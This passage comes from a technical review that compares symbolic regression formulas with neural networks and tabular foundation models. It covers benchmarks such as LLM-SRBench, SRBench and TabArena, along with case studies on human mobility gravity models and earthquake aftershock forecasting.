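Cheng and colleagues sorted the word problems by the simplest kind of formula that reproduces their answers. Fifty-one are linear, multiplicative, quadratic or rational, and at least one formula method answered every out-of-range question exactly for each of these. The other 49 involve conditions, whole-number operations, repeated steps, searches or roots. On this group, PySR's share of exact answers fell to 58 percent, while TabPFN's was 1.2 percent. Twenty-three of the 49 problems were not solved by any formula method.

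On the competition problems, PySR got 15.7 percent of answers exactly right outside the training range, and the best formula method got 18.3 percent. Even these scores overstate how well the methods did, because always predicting the largest training answer scores 10.4 percent. Many of the programs behind these problems loop or search through cases. Writing such a calculation as a single formula can make it very long, because the formula has to repeat intermediate results, and a short one may not exist.

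In other problems a short formula did exist, but PySR missed it. A polynomial of degree 2 gave exact answers to every question in the 19 quadratic problems, while PySR did so for 82 percent. In one competition problem, the polynomial with reciprocals answered most questions and PySR answered 3.8 percent. Ordinary polynomial regression fits one fixed form, so it always finds the formula when that form is right.

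### Formulas for rates of change

Networks can also extrapolate when their structure suits the problem. A neural ODE is a network that learns how fast a system changes in each state, and a numerical solver adds up the small changes to predict the path. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, trained such networks on noisy simulations of a pole swinging on a cart and of bacteria adapting to a change in nutrients. A network trained on only the first second of the pole's motion predicted it accurately for five times as long. Another, trained on the bacteria's responses to two improvements in their food, predicted their response to a deterioration to within 5 percent.

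Outside the training region, the network's errors on the pole were low for starting positions and speeds that lie on the same paths as the training data. It was predicting states like those it had seen, from new starting points. PySR's out-of-range answers in TabularMath are extrapolation in a stronger sense.

Ioannou and colleagues also gave PySR the bacterial data and asked for the three equations behind it. Without noise, it found all three when given the bacteria's growth rate as an input, but only one without it. It missed a fraction of the form a/(a + c). In the data, a was about eight times as large as c, so the fraction stayed close to 1 and a simpler formula fitted almost as well. A researcher who supplies the growth rate has done part of the work of finding the formula.

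With 5 percent noise, PySR found one equation of the three even with the growth rate supplied. For another, the truth was

2.079 − 3.78r − g − g·a

where g is the growth rate, and r and a describe the cell's ribosomes and amino acids. PySR returned 1.410 − g. The average of g is 1.410, so the answer has an average of zero and keeps only one of the true terms.

Ioannou and colleagues then trained a neural ODE on the noisy data and gave PySR the network's smooth predictions instead. PySR now found two of the equations, and for the third it returned 2.006 − 3.67r − g, which lacks only the smallest term, g·a, with an average of 0.045. The network seems to have removed noise that hid the formula. But it had also learned from twelve simulations, while PySR's direct search used one, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra data.

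### Why a formula that exists may go unfound

The transition formula assumes a perfect search. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) proves that no fast method can guarantee a perfect search, unless fast methods also exist for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

The proof recasts a known hard problem as symbolic regression. The unbounded subset sum problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers, each used as often as you like, can add up to a given target. For example, 6, 10 and 15 can make 31, as 6 + 10 + 15, but no combination makes 29. To turn this into symbolic regression, the proof uses a dataset with a single row, in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 29, and allows only the plus sign. A formula can fit this row perfectly exactly when the numbers can add up to the target, so a program that always found the best formula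 quickly would also solve every subset sum problem quickly. Allowing an added constant doesn't make the problem easier, because a second row in which everything is zero forces that constant to be zero.

The proof concerns the hardest cases. With small numbers like these, a computer can list all the possible totals, so the problem is hard only when the numbers are enormous. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) finds a limitation in the proof and offers a different one, which represents all possible expressions as one graph. Neither proof shows how hard it is to find the formula behind a typical scientific dataset.

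The number of candidates shows how hard the search is in practice. Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression*, count the ways to connect a formula's parts when it may reuse intermediate results. With three inputs and five intermediate steps, there are about 1.2 billion arrangements, many of them equivalent, even before choosing which operation goes where. Their program samples at most 200,000 arrangements, and it failed to find the short formula sin(x) + sin(x² + x) because the right arrangement was not in the sample. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, warns that the usual search programs have an unknown and probably significant chance of missing any given good formula. He instead tries every formula up to a certain size, which works only for small formulas.

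A program can also find the right form but discard it because it fitted the constants badly. Suppose the truth is sin(6x) and the program tries sin(bx), starting from b = 1. Small changes in b leave the two waves out of step, so the fitting routine may settle on a poor value, and the correct form then gets a bad score. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refitted the formulas that one search program had discarded. On average, 22 percent of them would have beaten the program's leading formula at the time, and in the worst run 66 percent would have. When the researchers changed only PySR's fitting routine, using a better one, the number of true formulas it recovered rose from about 5 to about 15 out of 129 problems.

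### How often programs recover the truth

Those 129 problems come from *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs in which a language model proposes formulas. Older benchmarks use textbook physics equations, which a language model may remember. LLM-SRBench has two parts. LSR-Transform rearranges 111 physics problems so that a different variable becomes the outcome. LSR-Synth adds invented but plausible terms to known equations in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

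A second language model judged whether each answer had the same form as the true equation, ignoring the values of the constants. It agreed with human judges on 94.6 percent of a sample of answers. The best program recovered 31.5 percent of the LSR-Transform formulas. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1 percent for LSR-Synth, but that is the best score in materials science alone. The best program's average score across all LSR-Synth fields, weighted by the number of problems in each, was between 13 and 14 percent.

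Scores have not clearly risen since. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), from October, reports that its best method recovered 12.7 percent of the formulas in LSR-Synth, compared with 5.2 percent for PySR. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit percentages for every method on the benchmark. These figures are hard to compare because each study uses its own judge, language models and computing limits. LLM-SR, which led on LSR-Synth in 2025, recovered between 4.7 and 5.4 percent of the formulas in the October study and about 8 percent in the tests of Wang and colleagues. The October study paired LLM-SR with three open-weight language models, so its scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts a problem as solved when the predictions fall within a set tolerance, whatever the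 formula's form.

The invented terms may also be less original than their designers hoped. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) finds that a fixed library of formulas, built without regard to what the variables mean, reaches a large fraction of the problems.

A program can predict well without finding the true formula. On the materials problems in LLM-SRBench, LLM-SR with the language model GPT-4o-mini came within 10 percent of the truth at every test point for 88 percent of problems, but found the right formula for only 20 percent. Kahlmeyer and colleagues saw the same pattern on 130 older problems, where many programs had an average R² close to 1 but recovered few formulas. Most of the programs' answers were long approximations. Finding the true formula matters more outside the training range, where every method's error grew in LLM-SRBench, and the methods that recovered more true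 formulas had smaller errors.

In all of these experiments except TabularMath's harder problems, the data were generated from a fairly short formula, and the table contained every variable in it. Under those conditions, a network gains nothing from its greater flexibility. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well formulas predict when the data come from something else, such as a differential equation whose solution has no closed form. For the swinging pole, one line of algebra gives the acceleration in any position, but nobody knows a closed-form expression for the angle at a given time. A program that searched for the angle as a function of time could find only approximations, however precise the measurements were.

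## Do formulas keep up with networks on ordinary data tables?

Most tables that people want to predict from have no known formula behind them. The price of a house or the cost of a hospital stay has many causes, and a table records only some of them. Researchers in symbolic regression call prediction from such tables a "black-box" problem. They have no known formula to compare against, so they can judge a program's formula only by its size and its error on held-out rows.

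### SRBench

La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues built SRBench, the best-known collection of such problems, to compare symbolic regression with ordinary machine learning (*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, 2021). They ran 14 symbolic regression programs and 7 standard methods ten times on each of 252 problems, 122 of which had no known formula. The standard methods were linear regression, kernel ridge regression (a smooth curve-fitting method), a simple neural network and four ensembles of decision trees.

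William Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming, quotes the main findings. The program Operon produced significantly more accurate formulas, and FEAT produced significantly smaller ones. Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR together gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. All four are symbolic regression programs, so formulas seemed to keep up well in 2021.

The choice of tables helped them. Aldeia and colleagues point out that half of the black-box problems were variants of the Friedman datasets, a synthetic family named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. The usual Friedman formula is

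y = 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅ + noise

Without the noise, the formula has 23 symbols. Some versions also contain irrelevant columns, and one has 50 inputs, 45 of which don't affect the outcome. About half of the tables "without a known formula" therefore came from a formula short enough to read.

*Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black-Box Counterparts?* (2024) compares methods on 110 tables from the same public collection, with the Friedman sets removed. The readable model was a weighted sum of the inputs, their powers and their pairwise products. A penalty set many weights to zero and was larger for powers and products than for plain inputs. On tables with a numerical outcome, the model's average R² on test data was 0.68, against 0.72 for random forests, 0.69 for XGBoost and 0.54 for a neural network. It came within 5 percent of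 the best method on 62 percent of these tables.

The formulas' win over the network is weak evidence, because the network had a single hidden layer of at most five units, or at most 61 constants with ten inputs. Their near-tie with the tree ensembles is better evidence, but the tables were small, averaging 856 rows, and coming within 5 percent of the best result is a looser standard than matching it.

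### SRBench 2.0 has no network to beat

For the second edition of SRBench, Aldeia and colleagues raised the number of symbolic regression programs to 25 and cut the number of black-box tables to 12. (The benchmark also has 12 problems with known laws or established empirical relationships.) They first discarded tables that were too easy, such as those where linear regression had an R² above 0.99. They then grouped the rest into 12 clusters, by table size and by how well the earlier programs had done on them, and kept the table nearest the centre of each. Three of the 12 are still Friedman tables, the most they allowed.

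No program was best on every table, and none failed on all of them. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD had some of the highest overall scores. Most of the leading programs directly fit the constants in their formulas. The trade-off between accuracy and formula size also varied by table. On the sleep apnoea table, FFX was the most accurate, but Rils-Rols came close with a smaller formula.

These scores are optimistic because the main comparison uses each program's highest test R² from its 30 runs on a table. One table, on vineyards, has 52 rows, with 13 in the test set, so the best of 30 results there depends a good deal on luck. A user also can't know which run will predict best on new data.

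A bigger problem is that SRBench 2.0's main comparison includes no ordinary neural network, XGBoost or linear regression, so it can show which program finds the best formulas but not whether those formulas predict as well as a network. One of the 25 programs, EQL, does train a small network, but only to prune it into a formula. SRBench's maintainers now ask authors of new symbolic regression papers to use the 2025 results in place of the 2021 tables. Authors who do will compare formulas only with other formulas.

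### A transformer that proposes formulas

The strongest results on those 12 tables come from RASR, a network that writes formulas. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment* (Otte, Franke and Hutter, 2026) introduces RASR, which is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 94 million constants. Genetic programming starts a new search for every table, whereas RASR does most of its learning once, in advance, then reads each new table and writes candidate formulas one symbol at a time.

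Its training had two stages. In the first, Otte and colleagues generated about 62 million tables, each from a random formula, and trained the network to write down the formula behind each table. Earlier networks of this type learned from tidy tables with independent columns and no noise. To make their tables more realistic, they took the inputs from a generator built to train a tabular foundation model, which produces correlated, partly redundant columns. They also added irrelevant columns to the tables and noise to 60 percent of the tables. In a smaller version of the model, training on tables in the older style roughly doubled the shortfall in accuracy.

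In the second stage, the network was no longer given the true formula. It generated 128 candidate formulas for each table, and a fitting routine adjusted their constants on some of the rows. Each candidate then received a reward for accuracy on the remaining rows, minus a penalty for length. Half of these tables came from functions that may not be expressible in RASR's vocabulary. This stage shortened the formulas from an average of 37 symbols to 27 and made them more accurate.

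On a new table RASR writes 1,024 candidates. It treats the constants in them as starting values and refines them by Levenberg–Marquardt. To return a single formula, it then picks the candidate with the highest value of

R² − γ·size

where cross-validation on the training rows sets γ to 0, 0.01 or 0.1. With γ = 0.01, an extra symbol has to raise R² by at least 0.01 to be worth including.

Across the 12 black-box tables, RASR had the best average rank for test R² among 28 methods. Otte and colleagues used the median of each method's runs, which is fairer than using the best run. RASR's formulas averaged 27 symbols. Two of its closest rivals, EQL and PS-Tree, needed about five times and a hundred times as many, respectively. A plain linear regression on ten inputs has 41 symbols, so RASR's typical formula either leaves out some of the columns or uses each of them sparingly.

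Otte and colleagues also measured how much the error would fall if a user switched to the best method for each table. For the main model, it would fall by 7.4 percent on average. Two variants with heavier penalties on length returned formulas of 18 and 10 symbols and were somewhat less accurate. All three are on the Pareto front, along with only two other programs.

RASR was trained on tables with at most 11 inputs and 1,024 rows, so it accepts at most 11 inputs and 2,048 rows. Four of the 12 tables exceed these limits, two with too many columns and two with more than 17,000 rows, so RASR used only part of each. On the other eight, the possible gain from switching away from RASR falls to about 4 percent, compared with just under 10 percent for the next best method. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that averages over 12 tables are uncertain.

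The study compares RASR only with other symbolic regression methods. It does not include the tabular foundation model TabPFN, although RASR processes tables with a design that follows an earlier TabPFN. One of the study's three authors, Frank Hutter, also works at Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN. Without that comparison, the study shows that RASR produces better short formulas than other programs do, but not how much accuracy a user loses by requiring a short formula.

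### Competitive formulas that nobody can read

*Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) tested formulas against standard machine learning. Its method generates a batch of small random formulas rather than searching for a good one, finds the weighted sum of them that best predicts the model's current errors, adds a tenth of that sum to the model, and repeats with a new batch. It stops when the predictions on validation rows stop getting closer to the true outcomes.

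A weighted sum of as many independent formulas as there are training rows could fit the training outcomes exactly, including their noise. Ortega and colleagues therefore make the size of each batch proportional to the square root of the number of rows, and they penalise large weights. The total still grows quickly, because with 900 training rows each batch has 5 × √900 = 150 formulas, and fifty rounds produce 7,500.

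On the 122 black-box tables of the 2021 SRBench, the method ranks third for accuracy, behind Operon and ahead of XGBoost, although its lead over XGBoost is not statistically significant. It ranks first on the 60 real-world tables, which exclude those generated from the Friedman formula. This shows that sums of simple expressions can compete with boosted trees on small tables.

The formulas are long, however. Only AdaBoost and random forests produce larger models. In a separate test on six datasets, the version that Ortega and colleagues chose for the benchmarks had a median of 53,600 symbols, or about 18 pages, and an R² of 0.970. The smallest version had 12,500 symbols, or about 4 pages, and an R² of 0.941. Ortega and colleagues call size the method's clearest limitation.

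They also tried the method on 200 tables from the TALENT benchmark, where the task is to predict a category. Against 31 other algorithms, it came 11th on the 120 tables with two categories, below XGBoost and LightGBM (another boosted-tree program) but above random forests and ResNet, a deep network. It came 13th on the 80 tables with more categories, close to the boosted trees. Sums of formulas therefore do not lead on classification, even with tens of thousands of symbols.

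### The networks they would have to match

Until recently, boosted trees such as XGBoost were the strongest general method for tables, so a formula that tied with XGBoost matched the best available. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. *TabPFN-3* (Prior Labs, technical report, May 2026) describes a network with 58 million constants for predicting numbers and another with 53 million for predicting categories. For a new table, each network takes in the training and test rows together, condenses each row into a list of numbers, and predicts the outcome for each test row by comparing that row with the training rows.

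The main test is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables chosen from 1,053 candidates to represent real-world data. TabPFN-3 came first. It won more than 80 percent of its comparisons with tuned ensembles of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the three leading boosted-tree programs, and 56 percent against AutoGluon's strongest setting, which tunes and combines many models for four hours. A version that uses extra computation on each table won over 93 percent of its comparisons with the boosted trees and 69 percent with AutoGluon. That version leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A 200-point lead means winning about three contests in four.

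TabPFN-3 also ranks first on 274 tables from TALENT, in both regression and classification. Prior Labs tested it on tables with up to a million rows and up to 200 columns, and on tables with about a thousand rows and up to 20,000 columns. The competitors Prior Labs lists on TabArena include tree ensembles, deep networks and other foundation models, but no symbolic regression program.

No published study appears to test compact formulas against a current tabular foundation model on ordinary tables. Cheng and colleagues compared PySR with TabPFN, and PySR did much better, but their data came from formulas and programs. The available evidence on ordinary tables comes from models that are more readable than a network but longer than a compact formula.

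### Additive models, between formulas and networks

A generalized additive model predicts with a sum of separate curves, one for each input:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the explainable boosting machine, a popular modern version, each curve is a series of flat steps. The program divides each input's range into bins and learns a height for each bin by boosting, one input at a time. A person can plot every curve, read off the height for each input of a new case, and add the heights to get the prediction.

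This makes the model readable, but it is still not a compact formula. With ten inputs and 100 bins each, it has 1,000 heights, and writing them all out would take thousands of symbols. A reader looks at ten plots instead. The staircases can also follow a sudden jump, such as a price that changes at a threshold, which is hard to do with a short formula in exp, log and sin.

On the other hand, a sum of separate curves cannot represent a product of two inputs. Suppose the outcome is x₁·x₂, a formula with three symbols, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best additive model is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, with an R² of 0.86. If the inputs run from −1 to 1 instead, the effect of x₁ reverses with the sign of x₂, and the best additive model is a constant, with an R² of 0. Explainable boosting machines can add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps, but a table with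 many inputs has many possible pairs.

*Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (Gerber and Lloyd, 2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, polynomials, tree ensembles and TabPFN v2.5 on 55 regression datasets. TabPFN ran out of memory on one. On the other 54, it came first 42 times and had an average rank of 1.62 among nine models, while the next best model averaged about 4. Gerber and Lloyd tuned the other models for each dataset but did not tune TabPFN.

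Their polynomial model is the closest of the nine to a formula. For each input it includes powers up to a chosen degree, and it can add the product of each pair of inputs. With eight inputs, degree five and all the products, it has 69 terms, or about 400 symbols once written out. This is longer than anyone would call compact, though a person can inspect each term. (The name Chebyshev refers to the way the program arranges the powers to keep the arithmetic accurate.)

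Gerber and Lloyd sorted the datasets into four fields. The table gives the average R² for each field, with a small adjustment for the number of inputs.

| Field (number of datasets) | TabPFN v2.5 | XGBoost | Polynomial | Explainable boosting machine | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and simulation (13) | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.827 | 0.796 | 0.674 |
| Behavioural and social (10) | 0.620 | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.398 |
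| Physics, chemistry and life sciences (16) | 0.723 | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.626 | 0.545 |
| Economics and pricing (16) | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.788 | 0.797 | 0.636 |

TabPFN leads the polynomial by 0.06 to 0.12 and the explainable boosting machine by 0.06 to 0.15. In the behavioural row, TabPFN's figure covers only nine of the ten datasets. The gap is widest in engineering, where one might expect formulas to do best because many of the outcomes follow physical laws. The polynomial leaves 17 percent of the variation there unexplained, three times as much as TabPFN.

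On the engineering datasets, a single decision tree has almost the same average R² as the polynomial, 0.820, but a much worse average rank, 7.1 against 4.5. The most likely explanation is that the polynomial does fairly well on most of these datasets and very badly on a few, which lowers its average R².

Among the models that don't need a graphics processor, the additive model was competitive. Its average rank was 4.24 out of eight, against 3.47 for XGBoost, 3.95 for the polynomial and 4.40 for random forests. Gerber and Lloyd used a statistical test that cannot distinguish average ranks less than 1.42 apart, so these four models are statistically tied. They also switched off the terms for pairs of inputs to save computing time, which may have worsened the explainable boosting machine's results.

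A formula of 27 symbols would probably trail TabPFN on most of these datasets, since the polynomials could use hundreds of symbols and still trailed it in every field. Symbolic regression might close some of the gap with ratios, exponentials or products of three inputs, none of which the polynomials contain. Gerber and Lloyd used TabPFN 2.5, and Prior Labs has since found that TabPFN-3 is significantly more accurate. TabPFN is much slower than the polynomial, taking 1.25 seconds to make 1,000 predictions compared with 3.5 milliseconds.

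### Tables where the simple model is enough

Averages also hide that readable models predict as well as their rivals on some tables. Gerber and Lloyd reran five of their models on eight full-size datasets, without the main comparison's limits of 50 inputs and 50,000 rows. They left out TabPFN, so XGBoost is the strongest rival in this check.

On 163,000 records of medical charges, which have only three inputs, the polynomial scored 0.979 and XGBoost 0.978. Linear regression scored 0.825, so the curvature matters, but a degree-five polynomial captures it with 19 terms, or about 100 symbols, which would fit on a few lines. The prices of 54,000 diamonds were nearly as easy to predict, with the polynomial scoring 0.943 and XGBoost 0.946. On a music dataset with about 1,000 rows and 117 inputs, linear regression scored 0.756 and XGBoost 0.647.

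XGBoost did better than the polynomial on other datasets. It scored 0.580 to the polynomial's 0.398 on 582,000 New York taxi rides, and 0.910 to 0.837 on 21,000 superconducting materials with 79 inputs. Having many rows doesn't by itself make formulas less accurate than XGBoost, since the medical dataset is also large. The medical dataset has few inputs and the taxi dataset has nine, but eight datasets are too few to show that the number of inputs explains the difference.

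It would be useful to know which kind of table one has before fitting any model. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) computed hundreds of properties for each of the 51 TabArena tables, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and how strongly the columns depend on one another. They then checked which properties went with a win for one type of model over another.

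With so many properties, some will match the results by chance, so Herre and colleagues corrected for the number of tests and kept only associations that held up when they resampled the tables. No property met this standard for neural networks versus tree-based models. For foundation models versus all others, only a measure of how unevenly information is spread across the columns did. But when they used it to predict the winner on a table they had held back, it did no better than always guessing the type of model that wins more often.

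Their study did not include short formulas, and they note that 51 tables may be too few to reveal a real pattern. If such a pattern is hard to find even between networks and trees, there is little basis yet for a rule about when a formula will be enough. Finding out whether a short formula is good enough for a new table therefore requires fitting a strong network as well and comparing their errors.

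## Have formulas matched networks on real scientific problems?

Scientists in several fields have fitted both a network and a short formula to their own data. Nobody knows the true formula, and there may not be one. But the researchers picked their variables because they expected an orderly relationship between them, so a short formula should have a better chance of matching the network here than on an arbitrary dataset.

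### Trips between towns

Formulas have matched networks most clearly in predicting how many people travel from one town to another. Planners have long used the gravity model, a formula in which travel increases with the product of the two populations and decreases with distance. It is easy to read but only moderately accurate. Deep Gravity, a deep network published in 2021, predicts travel better by also using features of each place, such as its shops and roads. *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models* (Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a better formula could do as well as the network.

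Their data came from the movements of millions of mobile phones in the United States during two weeks of 2019. In each of six states (New York, Massachusetts, California, Florida, Washington and Texas) they split the towns into two groups. They trained on 1,000 flows between towns in one group and tested on flows between towns in the other, so no test town appeared in the training data. The six test sets contain 30,816 flows in all.

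The formulas had three inputs: the populations of the origin and destination and the distance between them. The researchers searched for formulas with the Bayesian machine scientist, which looks for the one with the shortest description length. They required the same form for all six states but let its constants, at most six, differ by state. The description length therefore adds up half the BIC for each state and counts the form's prior only once. Deep Gravity and a random forest of 1,000 trees received 39 inputs, including the formulas' three.

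### Reading one of the formulas

The search produced hundreds of formulas. The researchers singled out the one whose predictions lie closest to the median prediction of the whole collection:

T = A·[1 + B·(P·Q + C·Q + D) / d^α]^γ

Here T is the flow, P is the origin's population, Q is the destination's population and d is the distance in kilometres. The formula has 21 symbols, including six constants. In New York, A is 87, B is 0.000000289, C is 10,200, D is 103 million, α is 1.72 and γ is 0.97.

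The core of the formula is the gravity model's ratio, P·Q/d^α. When α is 1.72, doubling the distance d divides this ratio by 3.3. The exponent α ranges from 1.17 to 1.80 across the six states.

The term C·Q has the same effect as adding C people to the origin, because P·Q + C·Q = (P + C)·Q. The formula therefore predicts more travellers from a small town than its population alone would suggest. The term also lets the formula predict different flows in each direction between two places, which the classic gravity model cannot do. In Massachusetts, where C is 52,800, the formula predicts about 1,160 people going from a town of 10,000 to a city of 200,000 that is 20 kilometres away, and about 310 going the other way. In New York the two numbers are closer.

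The 1 inside the brackets keeps T from falling below A. As the distance grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and T approaches A. For two New York towns of 100,000 people each, the formula gives about 4,800 travellers at 10 kilometres, 180 at 100 kilometres and 93 at 500 kilometres. With the same constants, the gravity ratio alone gives 6 at 500 kilometres. Fitted gravity models also underestimate flows below about 100 people, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

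The formula's floor of 87 travellers probably exists partly because the researchers kept only pairs of towns with some travel between them. If applied to every pair of towns in New York, it would predict at least 87 travellers even between villages that have none.

### How strong were the rivals?

Across four measures in six states, the formula with the shortest description length beat Deep Gravity in 21 of 24 comparisons. Its form differs from the one above, but it depends on nearly the same ratio of populations to distance. Against the random forest, which was the strongest rival but is not a neural network, it won 13 comparisons and lost 11. Averaged over the states, the formulas and the forest were statistically indistinguishable on all four measures.

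The 21 wins over the network count for somewhat less than they appear to, because the four measures all score the same predictions and the 24 comparisons are therefore not independent. The usual measure in this field, the common part of commuters, also depends almost entirely on large flows. It is twice the overlap between predicted and actual flows, divided by the sum of both, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one flow is 10,000 and ten others are 20 each, and a model predicts 9,000 for the large one. It scores 0.95 if it gets all ten small flows right and 0.94 if it predicts zero for all of them.

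On this measure Deep Gravity did best, although its lead was not statistically significant. It did worse on measures of relative error, because it underestimates small flows much as the gravity model does. The formulas had an advantage on those measures because Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues fitted them to the logarithm of the flow, so an error by a factor of two counted the same for a flow of 50 as for one of 50,000. They kept the training procedure that Deep Gravity's designers had set up for flows between much smaller areas.

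The formulas also had less training data than Deep Gravity, which needed more than their 1,000 flows per state. The researchers then compared the models on data from Deep Gravity's designers, covering flows between census tracts within 25-by-25-kilometre squares in New York State. The formulas were the most accurate models there on all four measures.

A stronger test would include a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, which beats tuned tree ensembles on most ordinary tables and can easily handle 1,000 rows and 39 columns. If TabPFN also tied with the formula, there would be little reason to suspect that the 36 extra inputs contain anything useful.

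The researchers also gave all 39 of those inputs to the Bayesian machine scientist. Most of them rarely appeared in the formulas it found. The best new formula used the number of food outlets at the destination, the number of shops at the origin and the length of main roads at both ends. It was often slightly more accurate than the formulas with three inputs, but not significantly so. Nearly all of these features rise and fall with a town's population, so they can add little to a model that already includes population.

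### New states and many formulas

The researchers then tested the two leading formulas on six states not used in the search: Georgia, Illinois, Michigan, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania. They kept the formulas' forms and refitted only the constants. The formulas were as accurate there as in the original states. They beat the random forest on three of the four measures and tied on the fourth.

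This comparison put the forest at a disadvantage, because its predictions were averages over the six forests from the original states, while the formulas had constants fitted to local data. Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues therefore also averaged the formulas over the six original sets of constants, without refitting, and the formulas still predicted better. This shows that the formulas transfer to new states better than the forest does, but not that they would beat a new forest trained on each new state's own flows, which is what a planner with local data would use.

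The program's many formulas predict about equally well, so they form a Rashomon set. The researchers sorted 105 of them by hand to see what they have in common. They called a term gravity-like if it contains a product of the two populations, perhaps shifted by a constant, divided by something that grows with distance.

| Kind of formula | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|
| Only gravity-like terms | 17% |
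| Gravity-like terms along with others | 70% |
| No gravity-like terms | 13% |

The prior gave no preference to gravity-like formulas, so the data must have favoured them. But the 87 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the 105 formulas are likely to be variants of one another. The program makes each formula by changing the previous one, and the researchers took their sample from the ends of five such runs, so the result is closer to five searches that mostly agreed than to 105 independent discoveries.

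Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues offer two explanations for the success. The first is that a search guided by description length copes well with sparse and noisy data, and these datasets can't grow the way a language model's training text can, because a state has only so many towns. The second is that the flows really do follow a simple rule, perhaps because individual quirks cancel out across millions of people.

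The experiments can't fully show whether the formulas tied with the forest because data were scarce or because the underlying rule is simple, since the formulas always had 1,000 flows per state. Training every model on increasing numbers of flows from the larger states would help. As the data grow, the forest should pull ahead if scarce data explains the tie, but not if the rule is simple.

### Aftershocks

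The best-known case from earthquake science compares a network with an even simpler formula. In 2018, DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. They divided the area around each of 199 earthquakes into cells and computed how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. The network had to distinguish cells with at least one aftershock from cells with none.

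Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, describe the network as having 12 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. It has 13,451 weights and constants in total (650 in the first hidden layer, 2,550 in each of the other five, and 51 in the output). Six of the inputs are the sizes of the six components of the stress change. The other six are the same numbers with a minus sign, so they add no information.

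DeVries and colleagues evaluated the network by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without any. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The network reached 0.85, while the standard physical criterion for where stress triggers earthquakes reached 0.58. The size of that gap attracted wide press coverage.

Mignan and Broccardo then reached about the same AUC with a logistic regression that has two fitted parameters. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, so it is equivalent to a neural network with a single unit. The formula fits on one line, while the original network has more than 6,000 times as many parameters. That network had looked impressive because its creators compared it with a poor predictor rather than a good simple one.

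The roughly 131,000 cells also gave a deep network less to learn from than the same number of independent examples would. They surround only 199 earthquakes, and neighbouring cells around the same earthquake are far from independent.

### Earthquake forecasting since 2019

Neural earthquake forecasting has moved on, and the standard model that it has to beat is itself a short rule. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, treats every earthquake as a possible trigger for more. In one common form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

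rate(t) = μ + Σ K·e^(a·(m − M))·(t − s + c)^(−p)

The sum has one term for each past earthquake, which has time s and magnitude m. M is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, μ is a steady background rate, and K, a, c and p are constants. A larger earthquake triggers more aftershocks, and its effect fades with time. The formula has only five fitted constants, however many earthquakes the sum includes.

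Stockman (2024) tested five neural models against ETAS on a new benchmark, *EarthquakeNPP*, and none of them beat ETAS. The previous benchmark had leaked information from the test data into training and left out the region's largest earthquake sequence, and early comparisons had not included the models that seismologists use.

In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by giving a neural network the output of the ETAS formula as an extra input. When the record the models learned from included smaller earthquakes, the combined model forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above in the 2016–2017 central Italy sequence better than either ETAS or a purely neural model. It also gave the best timing forecasts on five other catalogues, mostly from California, when the smallest earthquakes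 were included.

This is probably because each part makes up for a limitation of the other. The neural component reads only the 20 most recent earthquakes, while ETAS sums over the whole record but assumes a fixed shape for how triggering fades. For magnitudes, the network did not consistently improve on the Gutenberg–Richter law, a one-line formula from the 1940s for how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones.

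In two more studies from 2026, a network gained little over a reasonable linear model. *PISAS v1.0* (D'Alessandro, September) describes a network that predicts the number of aftershocks in the 30 days after a large earthquake from five quantities available at the moment of the earthquake, including its magnitude and depth. On earthquakes from 2020 to 2025, the network had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error 5 percent below that of a straight line in magnitude alone, which implies an R² of about 0.48 for the line. The whole dataset has only 175 earthquake sequences, and the network learned from fewer because D'Alessandro held back those from 2020 to 2025 for the test. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a network could do with more data.

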